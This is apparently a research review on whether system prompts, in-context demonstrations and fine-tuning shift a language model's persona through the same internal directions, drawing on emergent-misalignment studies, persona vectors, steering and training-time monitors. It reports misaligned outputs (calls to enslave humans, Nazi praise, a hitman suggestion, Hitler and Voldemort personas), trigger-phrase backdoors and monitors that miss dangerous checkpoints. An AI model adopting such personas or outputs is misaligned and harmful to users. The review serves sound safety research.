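# Do prompting and fine-tuning shift a language model's personality through the same internal directions?

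## What is being compared, and what would count as the same mechanism

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example conversations and feedback on answers, until the model behaves by default as a helpful assistant. This assistant is a persona, meaning a consistent pattern of character and behavior that a model shows across topics. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that post-training sets this default without erasing other personas, which a suitable prompt can still bring out.

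There are two ways to change the persona a user meets. One is through the context window, the text available to the model while it writes. A developer can open with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a rude and careless doctor", or include demonstrations, which are example question-and-answer pairs. Researchers call learning from demonstrations in-context learning. A prompted shift is any change in the model's behavior or internal activity that the text in the window causes. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the text is removed.

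Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by resuming training on a new, usually small set of examples. The resulting change is a trained shift, which persists in every later conversation. Many researchers freeze the original weight matrices and train a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank matrix that they add to a frozen one. The smallest adapter has rank 1.

Prompting and fine-tuning can both make a model act like a villain, but they may not do so through the same internal mechanism. If they do, researchers could study prompted models to learn how to detect and repair fine-tuned ones. This would be easier because prompting takes little compute and can be undone. If the two methods only produce similar text, a monitor built from prompted models could miss a model that learned to act like a villain in training.

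### A narrow lesson that spreads

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after a model learns a narrow harmful task. Jan Betley and colleagues first described it in a February 2025 preprint. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding requests it had not seen. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It declared that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

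To measure this, the team sampled many answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence minimum excludes gibberish. The misalignment rate, the share of answers that meet both conditions, was 20% for the insecure-code model and 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1 it reached about 50%.

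The eight questions were a selection, and the misalignment rate depends heavily on which questions are used, so a rate means little unless the questions are known. The original experiments also included a preregistered set of 48 questions, on which the rate was 6% (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

In controls run by Betley and colleagues, neither training on secure code nor training a model to stop refusing harmful requests produced the effect. The most informative control kept the insecure code but had the user openly ask for it, for example to teach a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples.

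That control did not replicate when Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so if anything the order was reversed. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a finer measurement, the pull of the first training step. A judge may be able to detect *Nature*'s result only with a larger model or a larger effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but much of that quick cure came from a difference in the length of the training answers, and it went away after the experimenters made the lengths equal.

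Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, so the phenomenon cannot be a quirk of how companies train their assistants. In another experiment, they had a model continue number sequences under a system prompt that told it to be evil and misaligned, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers without that prompt. The fine-tuned model became misaligned too, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. A persona that began in a prompt thus ended up in the weights, although this does not show that it took the same internal form in both places. Demonstrations in a prompt can also make a behavior spread broadly without any training.

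### Directions in activation space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds that update to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers, and its vectors have 5,120 entries. The vector's values while the model runs are called activations, and the space of all possible values is called activation space.

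*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a second flow of information beside this upward one. Inside each layer, small units called attention heads weigh the earlier tokens by relevance and copy information from them into the current token's vector. A system prompt can influence a later answer only by this path. Fine-tuning changes what the layers add to the stream, and can do so even when nothing in the text is unusual. Both change the same vector, so their effects can be compared.

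Many properties of a model's behavior vary along a direction, that is, along some vector in activation space. A few directions together span a subspace. The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means: collect activations on one set of texts, collect them on a contrasting set, and subtract the averages. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, do this with 50 questions, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned one:

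$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{mis}} - \bar h_i^{\text{al}}\right)$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of an answer to question $i$, and $N$ is 50. Any other difference between the two sets of answers also ends up in $v$. Haseeb and Tahir say their direction may also carry differences of content or style. A persona vector is a direction of this type for a character trait. Researchers usually build it from answers a model gave under opposite instructions.

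Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Two interventions test whether a direction matters to behavior. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This can show that the direction produces a behavior. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction, $h \rightarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$, to test whether the model was relying on it for the behavior.

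Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Model diffing is the comparison of a model's internals before and after fine-tuning, often by checking which of those features grew. A function vector is an activation vector that researchers extract from demonstrations of a task and that makes the model do the task without them. A truth probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones.

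Beckmann and Butlin give a reason to think that training and steering could coincide. A simple LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector $b$ to the residual stream on every input. If $b = \alpha v$ for some existing persona direction $v$, then fine-tuning the adapter is literally steering the model along $v$. Whether ordinary fine-tuning takes that form is an empirical question.

### The persona selection model and its rivals

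*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known argument that prompting and training share a mechanism. The argument is that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, because it has to predict text written by many kinds of people, and that post-training picks out and refines one of those characters, the Assistant.

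The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats this as reasoning from evidence. Pretraining gives a probability distribution over personas. Each training example, an input $x$ with an output $y$, then raises the weight of the personas that would have answered $x$ with $y$ and lowers the weight of the rest. As Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(\text{persona})\,P(y\mid x,\text{persona})$$

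An example with invented numbers shows how this would account for the educational control. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability on an honest assistant and 1% on a saboteur, and that a saboteur is 100 times as likely to slip an unannounced security hole into a user's code. One such example moves the odds from 1:99 to 100:99, making the saboteur slightly more likely. If the user asked for the hole, as in the educational control, both characters would write it, so the saboteur would stay at 1%. Real training does not move in such clean steps, but the example illustrates why the user's request would matter.

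Training leaves a distribution over possible Assistant personas, and text in the context window narrows it further. Long prompts full of compliant demonstrations can stop a model from refusing. Marks and colleagues interpret these prompts as overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. On their view, prompting and training both supply evidence about the Assistant's persona. They also claim that persona directions inside the model respond to training data, system prompts and in-context examples alike, which suggests that a trained shift is also a kind of conditioning.

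Some of the evidence that models learn characters during pretraining looks solid. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play 275 roles and found the main directions along which the roles differ. These directions were nearly identical in the pretraining-only version of Gemma 2 27B, the one model for which they could examine such a version, though they had fed it text that the finished model had written. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text that matches the features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These findings don't settle whether prompting and fine-tuning reach the characters in the same way.

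Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, or that it is one coherent character in all contexts, and they accept that post-training can teach new skills. They also acknowledge a possible streetlight effect. Representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would keep finding the kind that fits the theory.

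In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue for a rival account, that prompting and fine-tuning work through separate mechanisms that happen to produce similar outputs. They gathered 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. For each question, they measured the distance in the original model between its activation and the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil for questions that were farther away. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The pattern was absent when they instead prompted a model into an evil persona. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data, not a switch to an evil persona.

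The contrast is evidence of a difference, but it does not fully support the conclusion. A single villain direction could produce both patterns. A system prompt is present with every question, so it could push the activations along that direction equally on all of them, while training could push hardest on questions that resemble its examples. The choice of questions may also contribute. Li and colleagues kept those that a small Qwen model had already answered badly under an evil system prompt, which may leave prompted evilness less room to vary.

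Another reason to doubt a shared mechanism is that training might damage something that a prompt leaves intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the ends of the rating scale in 19% of answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning partly breaks a model's ability to tell characters apart, in addition to any shift toward a darker character. But training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so much of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

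The other rival hypothesis is that prompting and fine-tuning shift the residual stream in the same direction but use different attention heads and layers to do it. A similar split between direction and components appears in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy and finds that the one with the most compact encoding in the residual stream has no attention head of its own, so messy, widely shared components can produce a compact direction. This hypothesis would amend the persona selection model more than refute it, since Marks and colleagues do not say which components should carry the evidence.

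### Four tests of sameness

"The same mechanism" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support the others. Four tests distinguish these meanings: whether prompting and fine-tuning share the same direction, causal control, components, and wider consequences.

The test for whether prompting and fine-tuning shift the model in the same direction is the cosine similarity between the prompted shift and the trained shift. Two random vectors with 5,120 entries typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014, in size. A cosine of 0.6 is more than forty times as large, so chance will not produce it. But the two directions are still well short of identical, because a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

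The floor of 0.014 is too low in practice, because the vectors that researchers compare are never purely random. Nadaf measured how far several fine-tuned models had shifted in a common direction. As a control, Nadaf ran adapters with random contents through the same procedure, and they scored 0.11. A cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline from vectors that went through the same processing.

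The cosine should also be taken between shifts measured from the same starting point, not between raw activations. Suppose, with only two dimensions, that the original model's activation is (10, 0), the prompted model's is (10, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, −1). The cosine between the prompted and fine-tuned activations is 99/101, or about 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement. But the prompt moved the activation by (0, 1) and fine-tuning moved it by (0, −1), so the cosine between the shifts is −1. The raw activations look similar only because they share a large first coordinate that neither intervention changed.

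Even shifts can mislead, though less severely. Suppose the first coordinate measures something unrelated to the trait, such as shorter answers, and the second measures the trait. If the prompt moves the model by (3, 1) and training moves it by (3, −1), the cosine is 0.8 even though the trait moves in opposite directions. A length difference like the one behind the quick cures in *An Emergent Mirage* could cause this. Researchers can correct for it by first subtracting the shift of a control that shares the unrelated change, such as a harmless fine-tune on answers of the same length.

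Prompting and fine-tuning have **the same causal control** if a direction from one setting governs behavior in the other. To test this, researchers take a direction from prompted answers, add it to the original model, and check whether the fine-tuned model's behavior appears. They then ablate the direction in the fine-tuned model and check whether the behavior fades. Both steps need a random direction of matched size as a control, since a large enough change in any direction disturbs a model. Adding the direction gives weaker evidence than ablating it, because a direction can cause a behavior without being the one that training used.

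Testing for **the same components** means going upstream to the parts that write the direction. Haseeb and Tahir run the original model and replace the output of a single attention head with the output that the fine-tuned model's version of that head produces. They then measure how far the residual stream moves toward the misalignment direction:

$$R(H) = \cos(h_{\text{patched}},\hat v) - \cos(h_{\text{base}},\hat v)$$

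Ranking the heads by $R$ shows which ones carry the trained shift. The same swap between a prompted and an unprompted run would rank the heads that carry the prompted shift, and the two lists could then be compared. Matching lists would not prove that the mechanism is the same, because a head on both lists may do a different job in each case. Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work in which different tasks shared many components, so they also move head outputs from one model to another and check that the behavior transfers.

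**The same wider consequences** is the messiest test and maybe the most informative about personas, since a persona is supposed to carry over to other topics. If a prompt and a fine-tune install the same character, they should also have the same effects in areas that neither specified, such as which questions the character answers badly, what the model represents as true, and whether it defends its claims under challenge. How reliably a model adopts a character's identity is a poor guide to these effects. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a system prompt got models to adopt the identity every time, and fine-tuning on the character did so 98.4% of the time. But the fine-tuning barely moved the model's internal representation of what is true, while emergent misalignment moved it considerably more.

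The three accounts make different predictions across these tests.

| Test | Persona selection | Separate mechanisms | Shared direction, different routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Shifts align well above a matched control | Shifts align no better than the control | Shifts align well above a matched control |
| Same causal control | A prompt-derived direction induces the trained behavior, and its removal weakens it | The direction works on prompted behavior only | A prompt-derived direction induces the trained behavior, and its removal weakens it |
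| Same components | Overlap likely, though the theory does not require it | Little overlap | Little overlap |
| Same wider consequences | Similar on unrelated topics and beliefs | Free to differ | Similar where the direction drives behavior, different where a route has side effects |

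## Narrow demonstrations that change behavior broadly

Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models, but a prompt can produce it too. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put narrow examples of bad behavior in the prompts of Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models, without changing their weights, and asked harmless questions about other subjects. With 16 examples, the misalignment rate ranged from 1% to 24%, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Misaligned answers began to appear with as few as 2 examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent misalignment.

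These rates support only cautious conclusions. The upper end is close to the 20% that Betley and colleagues measured in GPT-4o after training on insecure code, but the models and questions differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The lower end may be mostly noise. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers from fine-tuned models with different judge models and rules for borderline scores, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

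### Two explanations of the spread

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and context-following. A model learns to avoid harm, but it also learns to follow patterns in its prompt, which is why demonstrations work. When the demonstrations show bad behavior, the model can't do both, and it gives a misaligned answer if it follows the context. To test this, they told models which to prioritize. Models gave fewer misaligned answers when told to put safety first and more when told to put the context first.

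The persona selection model predicts the same result, though. An instruction to put safety first is evidence that the assistant is careful, and an instruction to follow the examples gives more weight to whichever character would have written them. The trend with model size doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because a larger model is probably better both at continuing a pattern and at guessing what sort of writer produced it.

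Harmless examples separate the two accounts better than harmful ones. They don't conflict with safety, so a model that simply continues the pattern should stay harmless. On the persona account, harmless examples can still lead to harmful answers if they point to a harmful character. The model should also show traits of the character that the examples never mentioned, such as its name or century, and a different character should bring different traits even if the length and format of the prompt stay the same.

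The persona account predicts movement along internal directions that distinguish one character from another. The context-following account requires only a weaker safety signal and some attention heads that copy from the examples.

### The same answers as behavior or as evidence

A model may not treat all kinds of context alike. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, held the harmful text fixed and changed only its presentation. They drew ten separate sets of eight reckless answers about finance and ten more about extreme sports. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each set in two forms, as demonstrations of how an assistant replies and as excerpts from third-party documents, and then asked it 64 broad questions.

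After the finance demonstrations, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after the same advice in documents. The difference was 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. All ten sets gave a positive difference in both subjects, and human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from found a similar gap. The effect also appeared on 35 questions with no link to money, physical risk, health or the law, where the finance rates were 28.6% after the demonstrations and 1.1% after the documents. In one of these questions, a person said they felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, while after the documents it suggested learning a few basic phrases.

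So exposure to harmful text can't be causing the damage, because the model received the same advice both times. The persona selection model explains this the same way it explains the openly requested security flaws. A reckless assistant and a careful one are equally likely to receive a document that quotes somebody else's bad advice, so the document isn't evidence for either persona. On this reading, the demonstrations are evidence about which persona the model is meant to have.

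Other results from the same study fit less well with the idea that a model infers its character from its past conduct. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers in a real conversation history as the assistant's own earlier turns, which should have been excellent evidence of its character, but the misalignment rate was between 0% and 4.8%. The rate rose to about half on Gemini only when the user also asked the model to carry on in the same way. When the same request followed safe answers of matched length, the rate was 0%. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following would produce this pattern, because a model that follows the request will continue with whichever kind of answer came before.

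Grok 4.1's results are some evidence for the persona reading. When asked to continue, it gave misaligned answers in finance 35.2% of the time if the harmful text appeared as its own earlier replies, but 1.0% of the time if the same request followed harmful text presented as output from an external tool. In sports, the figures were 19.0% and 1.9%. A model that was only obeying the request should have responded similarly in both cases, as Gemini did. But the difference between the sources narrowly missed statistical significance after Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

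On Gemini, the rate in finance fell from 40.6% with two examples to 7.8% with 64, as refusals rose. This is unexpected if each example adds evidence for a reckless character, because more examples should then not weaken the effect. The result comes from a single set of examples, so their content may be responsible, but it suggests that a long run of reckless answers can also make the model refuse.

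Liu and colleagues found no gap between demonstrations and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and only a weak one in Kimi K2.5. Smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Afonin and colleagues did find the effect in the Qwen family, so it must depend on the choice of model and examples. This is inconvenient for studying the mechanism, because outside researchers can inspect activations only in open-weight models.

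### Harmless facts that add up to a person

Experiments whose examples contain no harmful content are more telling. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs with details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each pair is harmless, and none identifies him on its own. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on them gave it a Hitler persona and made it broadly misaligned.

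In a 2026 post titled *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues then tested whether the same facts would work as demonstrations. They put a varying number of the pairs in the context window and asked ten questions, each in a fresh conversation. Five questions were about the model's identity, such as its name and birthplace. The other five came from the standard emergent misalignment set, on topics the facts did not cover, and a judge model scored those answers for alignment.

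Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after roughly six facts and nearly always after fifteen. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53. As with fine-tuned models, the size of the drop depends on the questions, and on a wider set of 38 the score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

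There was no harmful pattern here for the model to continue, so the simple context-following account does not apply. A broader version, in which following the context includes answering as whoever has been answering so far, is hard to distinguish from the persona account. A follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covered nine personas and thirteen models. The share of answers in the persona passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but with harmful personas they expressed the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The misalignment therefore depended on whom the facts described, as the persona account predicts.

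*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* goes further, using demonstrations with almost no content. The context held only nonsensical questions with one-bit answers, and the questions were the same for every persona. Models still inferred a past persona from the pattern of answers and acted on it when answering safety-related questions.

The facts have to describe somebody the model already knows. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* repeated the biographical protocol on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical characters. With 32 facts, the model took on the identity in 50.4% of answers on average, but the rate was 80% to 100% for famous figures and 0% for obscure ones. Five of the characters were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, which probably lowered the average.

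Berczi and colleagues also tried other datasets from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* as demonstrations, and three of them had essentially no effect.

| Dataset | Effect of fine-tuning GPT-4.1 | Effect as demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from Hitler's biography | Hitler persona and broad misalignment | Same persona, nearly always on Llama 3.3 70B after 15 facts |
| Kind goals of the later Terminator films | Malevolent goals when the prompt gives the year as 1984 | With the 1984 cue, evil answers about 30% of the time on Llama and 70% to 79% on GPT-4.1 |
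| Bird names from the 19th century | Answers as if it were the 19th century | No shift with up to 90 examples |
| Former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia | Answers as if in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s | No shift with up to 90 examples |
| Israeli dishes | Partisan pro-Israel answers on politics | No shift with up to 90 examples |

Fine-tuning on lists of bird names shifted the model broadly, but prompting with the same lists did not. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can call up only a coherent character that is well represented in pretraining, and that a list of birds doesn't point to one. This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the effect of fine-tuning. If prompting and training supplied the same kind of evidence about the same personas, prompting with the lists should have shifted the model broadly too.

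Part of the difference may be quantity, since training went through the bird dataset's 208 examples three times. Fine-tuning may also favor general rules over narrow ones. Betley, Cocola and colleagues note that a model could fit the bird data by changing only how it answers bird questions, but they suspect that fine-tuning penalizes such exceptions as more complex than a general 19th-century persona. A prompt changes no weights, so that penalty may not apply, and the model can treat the examples as a rule about birds. This would be a real difference between prompted and trained shifts, though nobody has tested it on these datasets.

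### Where prompts and training interact

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and demonstrations add to the same total evidence for a persona, extending the model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). If so, demonstrations should be able to undo training. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI doesn't need glasses. After two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, they recovered only 14%, which is consistent with training having built up too much evidence for a prompt to outweigh.

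Berczi and colleagues also trained a model to show the persona only when the question carried a formatting tag, and its results do not fit a single total. Assistant answers in the prompt reduced how often the persona appeared from 60% to 0% when they carried the tag, but raised it to 72% when they did not. They conclude that the model keeps separate estimates for tagged and untagged text, so the effect of a prompt depends on how closely it resembles the training data.

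A model can adopt the same identity through different methods and still behave differently. In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, through demonstrations, a system prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. The model introduced itself as Voldemort under every method. When they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused under demonstrations but gave advice under the other methods. The system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, while fine-tuning scored higher on some measures of harmful behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed under demonstrations and only partly adopted the character under a system prompt.

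These scores are rough. Most configurations had only 8 samples per question, and one measure of Voldemort's behavior fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when an open question replaced a leading one. Even so, the refusal under demonstrations is a reason not to treat all prompts as one method. A system prompt names the character, whereas the model has to infer it from biographical facts, and the resulting personas may differ as much from each other as from a trained one.

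### What the answers leave open

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does from evidence of why it does it, and they call for interventions before anyone makes claims about why. Liu and colleagues intervened on the prompt, so they can say that its framing causes the shift in susceptible models. The answers alone don't show which internal features produced the shift, because the same reckless reply could come from a villain persona, a weakened safety signal or obedience to an implied request.

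They examined the activations of one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, and found a direction for the combination of harmful content and a request to continue it. Activations moved further along this direction than along any of 100 random directions, both on new questions and in sports when the team had built the direction from finance. Steering did not show that the direction affected misalignment. The misalignment rate was 20.3% without steering. Pushing against the direction lowered it to 12.5% at moderate strengths but only to 18.8% at the highest, while random directions gave between 6% and 22%. Pushing along the direction also lowered the rate, to 9.4%. Berczi and colleagues had not yet looked for a persona direction when they published their post. They list as future work whether a Hitler direction in activation space tracks the model's claimed identity, and whether fine-tuning shifts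 it.

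## Directions read from prompts, and whether training moves along them

A model's answers alone cannot show whether it has taken on a villain persona or its safety signal has weakened, so researchers have looked for personas in the activations. Their most common tool is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and many later groups have adopted. Chen's team built each vector from a model's behavior under instructions, then checked whether fine-tuning had moved the model along it.

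### From opposite instructions to a vector

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe, which starts with five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions. If the trait is evil, one prompt in each pair tells the model to be evil, and the other tells it not to be. The questions leave room for the trait to appear. For example, one asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. The model answers every question under every prompt, for a total of 200 combinations.

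Models don't always follow the prompt, so a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives typical cutoffs. Answers written under the evil prompt must score at least 50 for evil, those written under the opposite prompt must score below 50, and both must score at least 50 for coherence. Without this filter, the average meant to represent evil would include refusals.

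Researchers then record the residual stream at each layer and average it over the tokens of each remaining answer. At each layer, they subtract the mean for answers that don't show the trait from the mean for answers that do, which gives one persona vector per layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Izawa and colleagues found that the vector's direction changes gradually through the early layers, turns sharply at layer 20 and then stays nearly constant. Researchers usually steer with the vectors from several layers, testing each one separately, and keep the one that raises the trait most.

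### Reading a prompted and a trained shift with one vector

To read a shift, researchers scale the vector to length 1, project the model's average activation onto it before and after the change, and subtract:

$$\Delta s = \bar h_{\text{after}}\cdot\hat v - \bar h_{\text{before}}\cdot\hat v$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the evil answers average (13, 9) and the opposite answers average (10, 5). The difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8). On a new set of questions, the unmodified model averages (10, 5), which projects to 10.0 on $\hat v$. With a villain prompt it averages (12, 9), which projects to 14.4, and after fine-tuning on bad advice it averages (13, 6.5), which projects to 13.0. The prompted shift along the evil vector is therefore 4.4 and the trained shift is 3.0.

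Both numbers are positive, but that doesn't show that the two shifts are alike. A model that moved to (15, 5) would also project to 13.0, although most of its movement would not be along the evil direction. Projection discards everything perpendicular to the vector, so researchers also need the cosine between the full shifts.

According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues' first results showed a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait the model then showed. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. The correlation is the basic evidence that a direction built from prompts is informative about training. Beckmann and Butlin go further and describe persona vectors as the mechanistic basis of emergent misalignment. A correlation can't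 support that, because fine-tuning might change the behavior by another route and move the projection as a side effect. Steering adds some causal support, since adding the vector makes a model behave worse and subtracting it makes the model behave better. Experiments that remove or inject such a direction during training test the claim more directly.

The source of the activations is also a problem. Of the recipes that *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares, only the persona vector depends on text the model generates. A vector built from the tokens of evil answers may respond to evil words, regardless of who the model represents as the speaker. If so, a misaligned fine-tune's projection would rise because it writes evil answers, whatever made it write them, and the strong correlation would partly come from measuring the same behavior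 twice. One check would be to feed the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model. If the original model's projection is almost as high when it reads them, the words account for most of the signal. Nadaf avoids the problem when building the direction by keeping the answer tokens identical and changing only the system prompt before them.

### Reading the model before it answers

Another way around the problem is to read the activations before the model has written anything. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They used opposite system prompts, as in the standard recipe, but took the activation at the last token of the input. Every ten training steps, they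 ran 115 neutral prompts through the partly trained model and projected its average activation onto each direction, which gave one score per trait.

They fitted a statistical model on four fine-tuning datasets to predict the misalignment rate from those numbers, and tested it on three others. The test covered 468 checkpoints of four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and 217 of the checkpoints had a misalignment rate above 6%. The statistical model missed 1.8% of these and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest. It missed 36.9% when they replaced the seven traits with seven matters of style, such as humor and verbosity, and 43.9% when they used random directions. Prompt-derived directions therefore carry information about trained misalignment that arbitrary directions mostly lack, and that information can't come from the answer text.

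The same experiments show that harmless training also moves models along these directions. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on reckless advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training left the misalignment rate below 0.5%, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the reckless training. Yet it moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless training did, and Qwen 65% as far. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics pushed the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. A single evil persona vector, built from answers in the usual way, caught most dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

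The monitor also depends on calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. It also gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it fired at the same checkpoint where the behavior crossed the threshold. They say it does not identify the cause of misalignment, and they leave open whether demonstrations in a prompt would produce the same signature as training.

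Ordinary training gives a similar but less consistent correlation. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four small models on mathematics and programming and examined seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking. For each concept, they measured the distance between the average activations for opposite examples, before and after training. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behavior, with absolute coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95, but the correlations for sycophancy and power-seeking were negative. They suggest that those two directions may encode the absence of the behavior. That is possible, but because the correlation can have either sign, it is weak evidence that moving along a direction means having more of the trait.

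### Attempts at a direct comparison

Few experiments directly compare prompted and trained shifts. *Personality Vector* (2025) used the same questionnaire to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompted with a personality instruction against versions fine-tuned to have a personality. The cosine similarity between their hidden states stayed above 0.90 at every layer. However, the comparison used whole activations rather than shifts from the original model, so it doesn't show that the instruction and the fine-tuning moved the model in the same direction.

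In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary questions under a system prompt describing an evil character, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. In another version, they mixed 500 evil examples that contained a trigger phrase with 500 harmless examples that did not, and the resulting model acted evil mainly when the phrase appeared. They report that the trained character, the trigger and prompts written to suit the character all involve overlapping internal representations. This overlap is less surprising because the prompts and triggers brought out a character that fine-tuning had already installed. A harder test would be whether prompting an unmodified model involves the same representations.

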